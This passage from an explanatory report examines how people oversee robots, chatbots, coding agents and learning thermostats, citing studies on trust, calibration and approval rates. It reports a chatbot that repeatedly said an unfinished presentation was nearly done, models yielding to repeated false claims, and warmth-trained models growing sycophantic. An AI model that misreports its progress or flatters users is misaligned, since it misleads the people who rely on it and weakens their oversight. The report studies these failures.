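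Each man had three sessions with the robot, Pepper. Each session began with four minutes of small talk on subjects such as travel or food. The man then imagined being stranded on a desert island and chose the most useful of three items, and Pepper argued for one he had not chosen. He also ranked five paintings, listened to Pepper's critique, and could then change the ranking. Pepper made sense in the first two sessions, but in the third it made irrelevant remarks, gave illogical reasons, interrupted, and asked the man to repeat himself.

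These errors reduced the men's reported trust in the robot and cut its influence on their choices by more than half. In *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when it messes up* (2026), Ayaz, de Visser and two other researchers from the study state that this happened whether or not the robot was expressive. The errors came in the last session, so tiredness could explain part of the change, but probably not such a large fall in influence.

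An overseer is right to give less weight to illogical advice. But the experiment could not establish how well the men told good advice from bad, because there is no correct ranking of paintings. They may have judged each of Pepper's arguments on its merits or stopped listening to the robot altogether. They also easily noticed that something was wrong, because an interruption is obvious to the person talking. The results therefore show how people react to errors they have noticed, but not whether a human-like body makes errors easier or harder to notice.

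The findings about expressiveness are less certain. When the animated Pepper made errors, two regions at the front of the brain became more active and worked together more closely. One monitors uncertainty and broken expectations, and the other helps people work out what someone else intends. In exploratory analyses, closer coordination between the regions predicted higher levels of oxytocin, a hormone usually associated with social bonding. Higher oxytocin predicted lower trust, which in turn predicted less influence. The whole chain of associations appeared only with the animated robot. Ayaz and colleagues conclude that people treated its errors as bad manners and the motionless robot's errors as malfunctions.

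With 25 men in each group, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant. Even if the true correlation were the same in both groups, the observed correlation could easily be significant in one group but not the other. With groups this small, even observed correlations of 0.5 and zero would not be reliably different. Topoglu and colleagues report that further analyses, including one that varied the order of the sessions, weakly supported the hormone findings, but none of these results show that oxytocin caused the men to distrust the robot.

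Accounts of the experiment also differ on whether trust fell more with the expressive robot, the result that matters most for design. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* states that trust fell faster and further with the expressive robot. Drexel University reports that trust fell sharply for both robots, but that the fall affected what people did only with the expressive one. The abstract by Topoglu and colleagues concludes that expressive design can make errors "disproportionately damaging to trust", but it bases this on the stronger brain activity and the link between oxytocin and distrust, not on a larger average fall in trust.

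The hypothesis that human-like robots carry a larger penalty is plausible and has modest support. It is consistent with the results for Onnasch and Hildebrandt's industrial robot and for the eyes on Sawyer's screen. The Pepper experiment also tested only one robot design and included only young men, so women or older people might react differently.

### Why people followed one faulty robot and not the other

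In the staged fire, people followed a guide robot that had just performed badly, while Pepper lost more than half of its influence. The timing of the errors may partly explain the difference. Pepper made its mistakes while giving advice, whereas the guide robot made them earlier, during a less important job, and then gave a clear instruction in the emergency. People did question the guide robot when it made an obvious error during the emergency. They seem to have reacted more strongly to an error in the current instruction than to earlier mistakes.

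The two groups also had different alternatives to relying on the robot. The men who talked to Pepper had already made their own choice and lost nothing by keeping it. An evacuee had to go somewhere at once and had little information about which way was safe. Suppose the evacuee thinks that the robot's exit has a 95% chance of being safe and the smoky hallway a 50% chance (both numbers are invented). After seeing the robot get lost, the evacuee might lower the first figure to 70%. That is a large loss of trust, but following the robot would still be the better choice. By contrast, someone who already prefers one painting to another would need to lose only a little trust in Pepper to ignore its opinion.

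People can therefore rely on a robot just as much while trusting it less, as long as it still seems better than the alternative. On this explanation, the 26 evacuees may have trusted the robot less after its detour but followed it anyway.

If this is right, warning people that a robot has made mistakes will do little to protect them in an emergency unless they also have another source of directions they trust. A building that uses robot guides would still need exit signs that people can see through smoke, and staff who can overrule a robot on the spot. Neither experiment tested this explanation, and they differed in many other ways, including the robots, the participants and the stakes, so other explanations remain possible. For example, each evacuee made a single yes-or-no decision, while the men with Pepper made several choices, so a partial loss of the robot's influence would be much easier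 to detect in the Pepper experiment.

### The same assistant with and without a body

Comparing a fire guide with Pepper can't isolate the effect of a body because too much else differs. A better method is to give people the same assistant with the same voice and change only the object the voice comes from. *Seeing eye to eye* (2023) describes an experiment in which participants managed a simulated team of two drones and two wheeled robots during a fire on an offshore energy platform. They had to put out the fire within a time limit, with help from an assistant that raised the alarm, reported what the robots had found and answered questions.

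Each participant worked with the assistant both as Furhat, a robot head with a projected face that moved its eyes between the participant and the display, and as a Google Home smart speaker. Both used the same male voice, and a hidden experimenter selected the assistant's replies from a prepared set, which kept the conversations similar.

People looked at the robot head longer than at the speaker and performed better with the robot head. The researchers conclude only that people "potentially" trusted it more. Most participants commented positively on working with a robot colleague, but a minority found its face unsettling or distracting.

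The researchers interpreted the longer looks as engagement, while Onnasch and Hildebrandt interpreted similar behaviour with an industrial robot as distraction. Both interpretations can be right. The robot head stood beside the display, so participants who looked at its face were not looking at their drones. But the assistant gave much of its information by voice, which people can take in while looking elsewhere, and its eyes turned towards the display. Someone working next to a moving arm has no such spoken information or eye movements to help them if they look at the robot's face when they should be watching its gripper.

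The experiment measured trust, engagement, performance and satisfaction, but not whether participants caught the assistant's mistakes, so it is unclear what the better performance means for oversight. A person who acts quickly on everything the assistant says will put out the fire sooner when the assistant is right, but will also act quickly when it wrongly reports that the fire is in another part of the platform.

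*Seeing eye to eye* reviews earlier comparisons, which also had mixed results. In a 2020 experiment by Kim and colleagues, people did a desert survival task alone, with a voice assistant, or with an assistant whose body they saw through augmented reality. They did better with either assistant than alone, and reported less mental effort when the assistant had a body. But in 1999, Van Mulken and colleagues found that an assistant's trustworthiness did not depend significantly on whether it appeared as text, audio, a cartoon or a lifelike video.

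Haresamudram and colleagues varied the body and the voice separately, because a speaker and a robot can also differ in how human they sound. Participants watched a video of either a smart speaker or a humanoid robot with one of four voices, ranging from less to more human, then answered questionnaires about how much they trusted it and how human it seemed. Both the body and the voice affected how human it seemed, but neither significantly affected trust.

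This result is hard to reconcile with the gain of d = 0.73 in the meta-analysis by Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch. The difference may be because participants only watched someone else's interaction and never had to decide whether to act on what the machine said. Results from the staged fire and the simulations differed, so how people rate a robot on a screen may not predict how they will treat one in the room. Questionnaires about a video also can't measure whether people would have caught an error.

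A body may also add little to a machine that already talks. Haresamudram and colleagues found signs that the voice influenced people's impressions more than the body did, except for trust. They argue that speech carries so many human qualities that people may perceive even a voice assistant or a chatbot with no picture as having a kind of body.

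## Systems that communicate in conversation

A chatbot's user often has more to check than a person working beside a robot, even though a chatbot has no body to watch. The chatbot's answer stays on the screen in plain words, and the user can ask for the reasons behind it. Someone who wants to know why a robot arm picked up the wrong part usually has to guess from its movements.

A chatbot's words may reveal little about what it is doing. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. One of them, a business owner they call Rhonda, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. The chatbot said several times that the work was nearly finished, but ten hours before the meeting it failed to produce the presentation. A progress report in a chat is only more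 text from the same system, so it doesn't prove that any work is under way. Asking to see the first three slides would have been a better test.

Challenging an answer has a similar weakness, because a chatbot may abandon a correct answer. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, reports a test that repeated the same false claim to seven language models. The most resistant model accepted the claim in 0.08% of its responses and the least resistant in 12.3%. Some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it.

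A chatbot can mislead a user who challenges every answer, even if it is far more likely to withdraw a wrong answer than a right one. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot gets 90 of 100 answers right. When the user challenges all of them, it withdraws 8 of the 10 wrong answers and 9 of the 90 right ones, so more than half of its withdrawals are mistakes.

### Fluent text and confident readers

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) argues that fluent text is weak evidence that a language model understands its subject. Readers can also miss what fluent text leaves out, even with the source beside it. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 306 people a source text next to what they presented as an AI translation. Some people saw a version that a language model had written to be easy to read,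 and others saw a version that the researchers had revised to keep more of the original. People rated the more faithful version higher for simple stories, but there was no reliable difference for difficult literary and philosophical prose. Participants gave one overall rating, so some may have noticed the missing content and preferred the easier text anyway.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones by reading its explanations. In the first experiment, 122 people each read a model's explanations of its answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers also extracted the model's internal confidence, a probability that users don't normally see.

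They then compared the two kinds of confidence. The score in this table is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Model and type of question | Model's own confidence | People reading the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
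| GPT-4o mini, short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The difference matters when a reader has time to check only some of the answers. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong and the reader can check 20. Choosing at random would find 4 errors on average. If the confidence ratings for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, checking the 20 lowest-rated answers would find 5 or 6 errors with a score of 0.59 and about 9 with a score of 0.75. The model contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but little of it reached the reader.

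People also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. Steyvers and colleagues grouped answers into bands by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps according to how many answers each band held:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in band m and N is the total. This expected calibration error was about 0.29 for people who read GPT-3.5's explanations, an average gap of 29 percentage points. The error was almost the same whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic.

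The second experiment, with 179 people, varied how sure the models said they were ("sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure") and how much they wrote. They gave a long explanation, a short one, or a bare statement of about nine words. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Expressions of doubt clearly lowered people's confidence in the answers. Longer explanations raised it, but they did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People's score for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements.

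Steyvers and colleagues also asked people to answer the multiple-choice questions after reading the explanation. People chose the model's answer 82% of the time, although the models were right only about half the time. When people chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. These figures imply that people rejected about 22% of the model's wrong answers and 14% of its right ones, and that they accepted a wrong answer in roughly 40% of all responses.

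Most participants had no specialist knowledge of the topics, so the study tested how well people judge an answer from its text alone. Users who can look up the answer elsewhere should do better. The models are also old, and today's models make far fewer errors on questions like these, which gives users less practice in spotting errors.

One remedy is to make the wording match the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the responses in which the two matched, and people's confidence then tracked accuracy more closely. People's own answers were no more accurate, however, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't give them a better one. The remedy also depends on the model's confidence being well calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current models are still overconfident on average, so wording that matched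 their confidence would pass some of that overconfidence on to people.

The explanations that expressed doubt began in the first person ("I am not sure") and often added impersonal doubts ("further research may be required to confirm this"). The experiment did not compare the two kinds of wording, so it can't show whether one works better.

Speech could be harder to check than text because a listener can't glance back at an earlier sentence or put two claims side by side. At 150 words a minute, a 115-word explanation takes 46 seconds to hear, and by the end the listener may have forgotten a statement of doubt made at the start. But a speaker's hesitation can also signal doubt, which print can't convey in the same way. The 1999 comparison by Van Mulken and colleagues found no significant difference in how trustworthy an assistant seemed in text and audio, but perceived trustworthiness doesn't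 measure how many errors people accept. A direct test would give people the same wrong answers in speech and in writing and count how many they accepted in each form.

### Friendlier manner, more errors

A friendly manner can lead people to accept more errors, because it may make users less critical and because training a model to be friendly may make it less accurate.

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People who received the more conversational answers found the information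 more credible. Because everyone received false information, differences in accuracy cannot explain the result.

Some participants could also check whether evidence supported the answer, and nearly half of them did. Trust fell only among people who clicked a verification button, and a small warning icon did not lower it. People who chose to click may have been more doubtful from the start, although one version of the assistant required everyone to click before continuing. McVerry gives no effect sizes, and each conversation was only one question long.

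In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real chatbot conversations in a warmer style with the same content. They trained five language models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on trivia, medical questions, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points.

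The size of the increase depended on what else the user wrote.

| User's message | Extra errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 points |
| Question with admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 points |
| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| Question with a wrong belief | 11.0 points |
| Question with a wrong belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 points |

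Retraining alone does not explain the extra errors. The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and these models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 lower. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on general knowledge. A developer who ran only those tests would probably miss the extra errors.

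This research measured the errors warm models make, but none of its participants had to decide whether to believe the answers, so it isn't evidence about checking. Liao and Sundar's experiment is evidence about checking but not about errors. A companion app could both make more errors and lead its users to catch a smaller share of them. Suppose a plain chatbot gets 12 of 100 answers wrong and its users catch 30% of the errors, so they accept 8.4. If warmth training raises the errors to 19 and the friendlier manner reduces the share caught to 20%, users accept 15.2. Of the 6.8 extra accepted errors, 4.9 would have occurred even if users had checked as well as before. Reminding users to be careful might restore their earlier rate of checking, but only the developer can undo the change in the model.

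### Human-like design in six countries

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that counts against a simple account these results could suggest, in which human-like design makes a chatbot seem like a person, so people trust it more and therefore check it less. In the experiment, 2,400 people, 400 each in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States, chatted with an AI system in their own language. One set of changes gave the chatbot a human name, a human emoji, informal language and a varying response speed. Another made it warmer and had it ask social follow-up questions. Each participant used a version with both sets of changes, one of them or neither.

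The version with both sets of design features seemed more human than the version with neither, by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, but it did not seem more intelligent or competent. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also measured trust, using survey questions and a game played for money. They found that human-like design did not raise trust everywhere, and report that a design that increases trust in one country may reduce it in another.

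The differences between countries are less certain. According to the abstract, human-like design increased anthropomorphism in every country, but the detailed results show a significant increase only in Brazil, Germany and the United States. With about 100 people per version in each country, an effect of 0.39 points would be significant only about 62% of the time. Even if the effect were identical in all six countries, we would expect significant results in only three or four. The country-level results for trust come from equally small groups, so culture may explain less of the variation than the researchers suggest. The experiment also did not test whether people who trusted the chatbot more caught fewer of its errors.

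### Staying with a chatbot that errs

People may keep relying on a chatbot after noticing its errors. Beacock and colleagues found that errors did little to change how much people used AI if they felt it had made them more capable. Rhonda kept using the chatbot after the missing presentation. Sal, a medical student, received investment advice containing a made-up figure and noticed it only after a long exchange. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he said. But the researchers recruited only daily chatbot users, so the sample would have excluded anyone who had stopped using AI because of an error.

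Users' attachment to a chatbot could also make it harder for its maker to correct. A company often has to fix a faulty chatbot by changing or retiring the model, which takes away the version that users know. *If I Can See You* (Chen, Zhan and Jin, 2026) reports interviews with 17 people who had AI companions, of whom 12 described the companion as a close friend and five as a romantic partner. The paper cites earlier research that links intensive use of companions to distress when a platform changes, a companion loses its memory or a company removes intimate features.

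Distressed users might press a company to keep a faulty model, but their distress is not evidence that they have done so or that any company has given in. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o's personality because of concerns that the update had made the model too ready to agree with users.

### Approving and interrupting coding agents

People also use conversation to assign work to AI systems. A coding agent takes a request in ordinary language, then edits files and runs commands, so its user has to oversee actions as well as answers. The user can approve each action before it happens, or let the agent work and interrupt it when something seems wrong.

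Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping, and half of turns last less than about 45 seconds.

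Anthropic interprets this as a change in how experienced users oversee the agent: they stop approving every step but watch for moments when they need to step in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives less weight to the rise in interruptions and describes experienced users as not intervening much more often. Interruptions are also an imperfect sign of oversight. Only 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped the agent because they had enough help to carry on alone. The experienced users are also those who kept using the product, so they may have differed from the others from the start.

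But the older practice of approving every action may have provided little oversight to lose. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission. That alone proves little, since most of the requests are probably harmless. To find out what people would do with a harmful one, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands. Software that checks commands automatically blocked 89%. The published figures are enough to work out how often the two agreed:

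| | Software blocked the command | Software allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the software missed, so requiring a person's approval as well would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. A second check is meant to catch what the first one misses, but people were no better at catching those commands than the others.

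The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, much as people watching for rare events miss more of them over time. Anthropic was arguing for its decision to make the automatic check standard. The testers had none of their own work at risk, and developers may be more careful with a real project. But developers may also see hundreds of requests in a day, which would make the decline worse.

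Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests for single commands. A plan is easier to judge because it describes the whole job in ordinary language. Users may also reject plans more often because a plan contains more to disagree with than a routine command does.

Users do much of their oversight after the agent has finished a turn. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but pushed back after about 46% of prompts, for example by asking for a correction. That is well above the 28.7% of replies in which Biswas and Lin found users visibly checking or challenging chatbots. One reason may be that code is easy to test, since users can tell something is wrong when a program crashes.

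Frequent pushback from users did not keep out security flaws, which don't usually make a program crash. Users who left all the coding to the agent pushed back about as often as those who shared it, but their code gained 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for shared work and 0.12 for code written by people alone. The users who left all the coding to the agent may have been less skilled or have worked on different kinds of projects, so the agent's larger role may not explain the whole difference.

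In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding agreed more strongly that they approved code they did not fully understand. In 59% of the responses about giving agents more autonomy, developers mentioned limits on what the agent could do, a way to see what it was doing, or a way to undo its actions. One developer wanted to decide in advance what an agent could access, change or delete "without having to supervise every action".

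Whether interruptions can replace approvals depends on how quickly an error does harm. Under the sampling formula, a user who looks at the screen at random times, on average once every ten minutes, has a 99% chance of looking while an agent spends 45 minutes on the wrong approach. A user who looks once a minute has less than a 2% chance of catching a command that deletes a database in one second, so a person or a program has to check that command before it runs.

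Such commands seem to be rare. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions taken by agents built on its models were irreversible, although it used Claude to classify them. A user who had to approve only those actions would get about eight requests per 1,000 actions and might read them more carefully. But even early in a session, before they had seen many requests, the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

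## Automation in homes and workplaces

The owner of a learning thermostat has fewer chances to step in than the user of a coding agent, who can read the agent's plan, refuse a command or interrupt it halfway. The thermostat changes the temperature several times a day without asking, often while everyone is asleep or out, and its output is warm or cool air instead of text. People can feel some of its mistakes, such as a cold bedroom, but not others, such as heating an empty house. This makes it a good case for studying how well people oversee an ambient system.

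### How a learning thermostat works

The Nest thermostat went on sale in the United States in October 2011 for $249, when an ordinary programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40. It was the first mass-market thermostat in the country to use machine learning. *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (Yang and Newman, 2013) describes how the original model used both the temperature changes that people made and readings from a motion sensor in the wall unit.

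A feature called Auto-Schedule took about a week to turn the temperature changes people made into a schedule, and revised it as they made more. With another feature, Auto-Away, if the motion sensor picked up no movement for about two hours, the thermostat treated the house as empty and switched to an energy-saving temperature that the owner could choose. Owners could see and edit the schedule on the wall unit, on a website or on a phone. The website and phone app also had an "Energy History", a record of when the heating or cooling had run.

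Both features had to infer something the thermostat could not sense. A person who turns the heating down at six on a Tuesday evening may want it lower every Tuesday, or may just have been cooking. If nobody passes the sensor for two hours, the house may be empty, or someone may be working in another room. A software designer in California told the researchers, "It makes assumptions, and I don't like the assumptions." He had turned the temperature down because his pregnant daughter was visiting and disliked the heat, and the thermostat then added the lower setting to its schedule.

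An error like this is hard to trace because the thermostat acts on it later. The house may be too cold a week after the guest's visit, when the owner has forgotten changing the setting. Yang and Newman point out that people usually notice the thermostat's own changes only afterward, and often not at all.

Owners who tried to correct the schedule could not always tell what their corrections had done. A man in Minnesota deleted the temporary changes the thermostat had memorised, and then found that it had stopped learning new ones. He didn't know why, and thought it was probably his own fault.

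### Close attention that did not last

Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people from 19 households with a Nest thermostat in 2012. In ten of the households, one person also kept a diary for three weeks. Most people were pleased with the Nest, largely because its screen and phone app were much better than their old thermostat's controls. Nine said that it remembered their settings well enough, but eight said that its learning did not work well.

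Many of the users supervised the thermostat closely at first, checking the schedule for odd entries and deleting them. A web designer in Michigan saw in the Energy History that his air conditioning was running for ten or more hours a day. He raised the setting by one degree, and the running time fell to six or seven hours.

People pay less attention to ordinary thermostats than to the Nest. In *Making Sustainability Sustainable* (2014), Yang, Newman and Forlizzi had 16 people with manual or programmable thermostats keep similar diaries. One had never worked out how to use the button marked "PRG". Another reviewed the settings twice a year, before summer and before winter. The Nest was meant to do the scheduling by itself, but its attractive design and readable records led people to check it more.

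The extra attention did not last. In August and September 2013, Yang and colleagues interviewed 15 people from nine of the original households, 12 to 21 months after they had installed the thermostat. Many could not remember when they had last looked at the schedule or the Energy History. Only two said they still paid attention to the thermostat to save energy. A man in Texas said, "It kind of faded into the background for me," which is what Mark Weiser had hoped computers would do.

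Yang and colleagues asked everyone they interviewed to open their thermostat's schedule and Energy History. In four of the nine households, people discovered that the thermostat was not working as they had believed, and the researchers think they would not have found out without the interview. With only nine households, the true share of such households could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 73%.

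An aerial photographer who had not looked at the records for about a year said that he just had faith in the thermostat. When asked why, he said that it was computerised and fancy, and that it lit up when he put his hand near it. The light showed that the thermostat had power and could detect a hand, but nothing about the schedule. People may therefore trust a more visible device more, even if it is no easier to check.

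*Evolving Needs in IoT Control and Accountability* (2018) describes a similar change in 12 households that used do-it-yourself smart home systems for two years. At first, people looked for detailed information on a web dashboard. Later, they wanted to look only when something was going wrong. This saves a lot of time, but it works only if people find out when there is a problem.

The Nest owners were fairly affluent, and many of them worked in software, so they were probably more interested in the thermostat than most people and understood it better. Other households might not have checked it as closely. The findings also concern the first model, and later models may make different errors.

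### Who noticed small automatic changes

A larger study, Energy Trust of Oregon's *Nest Thermostat Seasonal Savings Pilot Evaluation* (2017), counted how many people noticed when software altered the temperature of their homes. The service adjusted a household's thermostat schedule over three weeks, typically by an average of less than 1.5°F (0.8°C). These changes were expected to be too small for people to feel but to add up to a worthwhile saving over a season. Owners had to opt in, and they could override any change or leave the service at any time.

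The evaluators surveyed people who had accepted, once after the summer of 2016 and again after the following winter.

| Answer | Summer (121 people) | Winter (194 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed a change in temperature | 58% | 55% |
| Overrode some or all of the new settings | 54% | 58% |
| Overrode, among those who noticed a change | 70% | 79% |
| Overrode, among those who noticed none | 35% | 34% |

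More than half of these people noticed changes that were supposed to be imperceptible, and most of those who noticed adjusted the settings. So did about a third of the people who noticed nothing, presumably for everyday reasons such as a visitor or an unusually cold night. If a third of those who noticed would have adjusted the settings anyway, noticing led roughly another 35% of them to do so in summer and 45% in winter.

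The survey probably overstates how many people noticed. The evaluators asked these questions only of people who remembered switching the service on, and more than a fifth of respondents did not remember doing so. If none of those people noticed a change, the share who noticed falls to about 45% in summer and 43% in winter. Only 7% of the people invited in summer and 5% in winter answered, and those who disliked the changes may have been more likely to reply.

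There was also no comparison group of people whose schedules had stayed the same, some of whom would probably have reported noticing a change anyway. One reason to suspect this is that people reported noticing a change about equally often in both seasons, even though the service cut heating time by 4.75% in winter and cooling time by only 0.81% in summer. This is only a hint, because running time is not the same as indoor temperature.

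The overrides also had less effect than one might expect from their number. According to Nest, fewer than 5% of participants left the service, restored their old schedules or otherwise cut the process short. Most people who intervened therefore corrected the temperature but did not change the schedule that caused it, so someone who turned the heating up on a cold evening could still have the altered schedule the next day. Heating ran for about 28 fewer hours per thermostat over the winter, out of 596, and the saving had not faded by the end of the season.

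People had agreed to these changes, so the changes were not mistakes, although about a third said their homes became less comfortable. The survey is good evidence that people notice an ambient system when it affects their comfort, but weaker evidence of how often they would catch an error, especially one they cannot feel.

### Overrides that used more energy

People can also use an override to undo a system's benefits. In *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022) tested smart thermostats with 1,385 volunteer households in California. They offered a free thermostat to about half, chosen at random, and compared energy use over 18 months. Engineering models predicted that the thermostats would save 1.3% of electricity and 4.0% of gas. The researchers estimated that the thermostats cut electricity use by 0.09% and raised gas use by 1.70%, but neither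 effect was statistically significant.

The gas result is precise enough to rule out a saving of 4%. The electricity result has a margin of error of nearly four percentage points, so it cannot rule out a saving of 1.3%.

Logs from some of the thermostats show that people overrode the scheduled temperature about 1.7 times a day. They mostly made the house warmer in winter and cooler in summer, both of which use more energy. The phone app made this easy because people could change the temperature without getting out of bed.

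The households had programmed these schedules themselves, so they overrode them because someone felt uncomfortable or the day had not gone as planned, not because they had caught the thermostat making a wrong inference. The experiment is better evidence of what prompts people to intervene than of whether they can recognise an error.

Brandon and colleagues conclude that people's behaviour explains the missing savings, but their evidence about overrides is mixed. Households that overrode more often than the median used nearly the same amount of gas as those that overrode less often. Only the tenth of households that overrode most differed markedly, using about 0.45 therms a day (nearly a third) more than the comparison group, but they may have had draughty homes or other reasons to use more gas. Households that programmed more temperature changes than the median used about 8% less gas than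 the comparison group, though they may have been more careful with energy to begin with.

The Oregon service may have saved energy despite all the overrides because the software changed the underlying schedule. When a temporary override ended, the house went back to a more economical setting, whereas in California it went back to whatever the household had programmed.

### Discomfort as an alarm

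A software developer who lived alone in Arizona experienced two thermostat errors, one that he could feel and one that he couldn't. One afternoon in 2012, the house grew steadily warmer while he was working at home. He checked the thermostat and found the temperature at about 80°F (27°C), because the Auto-Away feature had treated the house as empty. He set it back to 73°F and turned Auto-Away off. He wasn't sure this had worked, so he walked past the sensor once an hour for the next six hours.

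A week later, he found that the air conditioning had run all day while he was out, which Auto-Away could have prevented. Unlike the error that had led him to turn Auto-Away off, this one was not something he could feel. He regretted turning the feature off but left it off because he expected it to repeat its earlier mistake.

When Yang and colleagues interviewed him again in 2013, his Energy History showed the air conditioning running through a weekend when he had been away. On ordinary days, his schedule let the empty house warm to 85°F. But the "Away" setting, meant for longer absences, was 80°F, so pressing "Away" used more energy than leaving the thermostat on its schedule. He thought it had been set this way since he installed the thermostat about a year earlier.

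The other cases from the Nest interviews fit the same pattern.

| What went wrong | Could anyone feel it? | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-Away let the house warm up while the Arizona owner was at home | Yes | He felt hot the same afternoon |
| Auto-Away stopped working while a Michigan family was out | No | The owner discovered it after several days |
| The "Away" setting cooled the Arizona house more than the daytime schedule did | No | Researchers asked him to look, about a year later |
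| The cooling came on while a Texas couple were away for the weekend | No | Researchers asked them to look |
| One of a California couple's two thermostats had no schedule | Apparently not | Researchers asked them to look |

Discomfort works as an alarm because it prompts people to check at the right moment without having to remember. Someone who opens the Energy History once a week, at random times, has about a 25% chance of looking during a two-day fault, whereas a person at home in an overheating room checks within hours. The Arizona owner's "Away" temperature was wrong for about a year, so he would probably have found the error by looking at the settings even a few times, if he had recognised the temperature as wrong. He used the "Away" function but said he paid no attention to its temperature setting.

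Discomfort can fail to alert people to a problem even when they are at home. A woman with a manual thermostat usually turned it up from 64°F to 70°F (18°C to 21°C) when she got home in winter. Once she forgot, and realised only after her husband had remarked on the cold two days in a row. She wrote in her diary that people seem to tolerate a wider range of temperatures than they recognise. A person who does feel cold still has to work out whether the schedule, the sensor or the boiler is at fault.

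If people correct mainly the errors they feel, their corrections will push the system in one direction. Suppose that in a month a thermostat makes ten errors that leave people uncomfortable and ten that waste energy in an empty house. If people correct eight of the first kind and one of the second, two uncomfortable errors and nine wasteful ones remain. A thermostat that learns from these corrections could then make the imbalance worse, because eight of the nine concern comfort. Yang and colleagues warn that a thermostat that learns only from people's adjustments could end up favoring comfort over savings. One owner had already complained that his heating stayed on longer than it would have under manual control.

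The Michigan web designer found the long running times by reading the Energy History. A record like this can reveal faults that nobody feels, but people have to want to read it. One man thought of two ways to make his schedule more efficient and then forgot about them. An office manager who learned that the cooling had run while she was out said she might start checking the thermostat before leaving, but soon admitted that she would not. Some of the waste continued because people did not care enough about it, and they may have been right that a few dollars were not worth the trouble.

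It is hard to tell whether people miss wasted energy because they cannot feel it or neglect it because it matters less to them than comfort. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving people equally costly faults to find, some they can feel and some they can't, and paying them the same amount for each one they find.

A survey of smart home owners is unlikely to reveal failures that the owners haven't noticed. For *Control in Context*, Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues (2026) surveyed 43 people who each owned at least four smart devices and interviewed eight of them. About 65% had experienced a device that did not work as intended. The usual problems were lost connections (33%), misheard voice commands (23%) and devices that carried out the wrong action or none (21%). In most of these cases, the person had just asked for something and could see that it had not happened. Because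 people can't report failures they don't know about, the 65% leaves out any device that was doing the wrong thing unnoticed.

When something failed, people tended to work their way closer to the device, starting with a voice assistant or an app that controls many brands, then using the manufacturer's own app, and then switching the device off and on. Half had restarted a device, while only 12% had contacted technical support. The general app often showed too little to explain the fault. One participant could see the thermostat's history in the Nest app but not in Google Home. Another had learned to check the app straight away to make sure the heating had come on "rather than just trust it".

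### When the house announces what it will do

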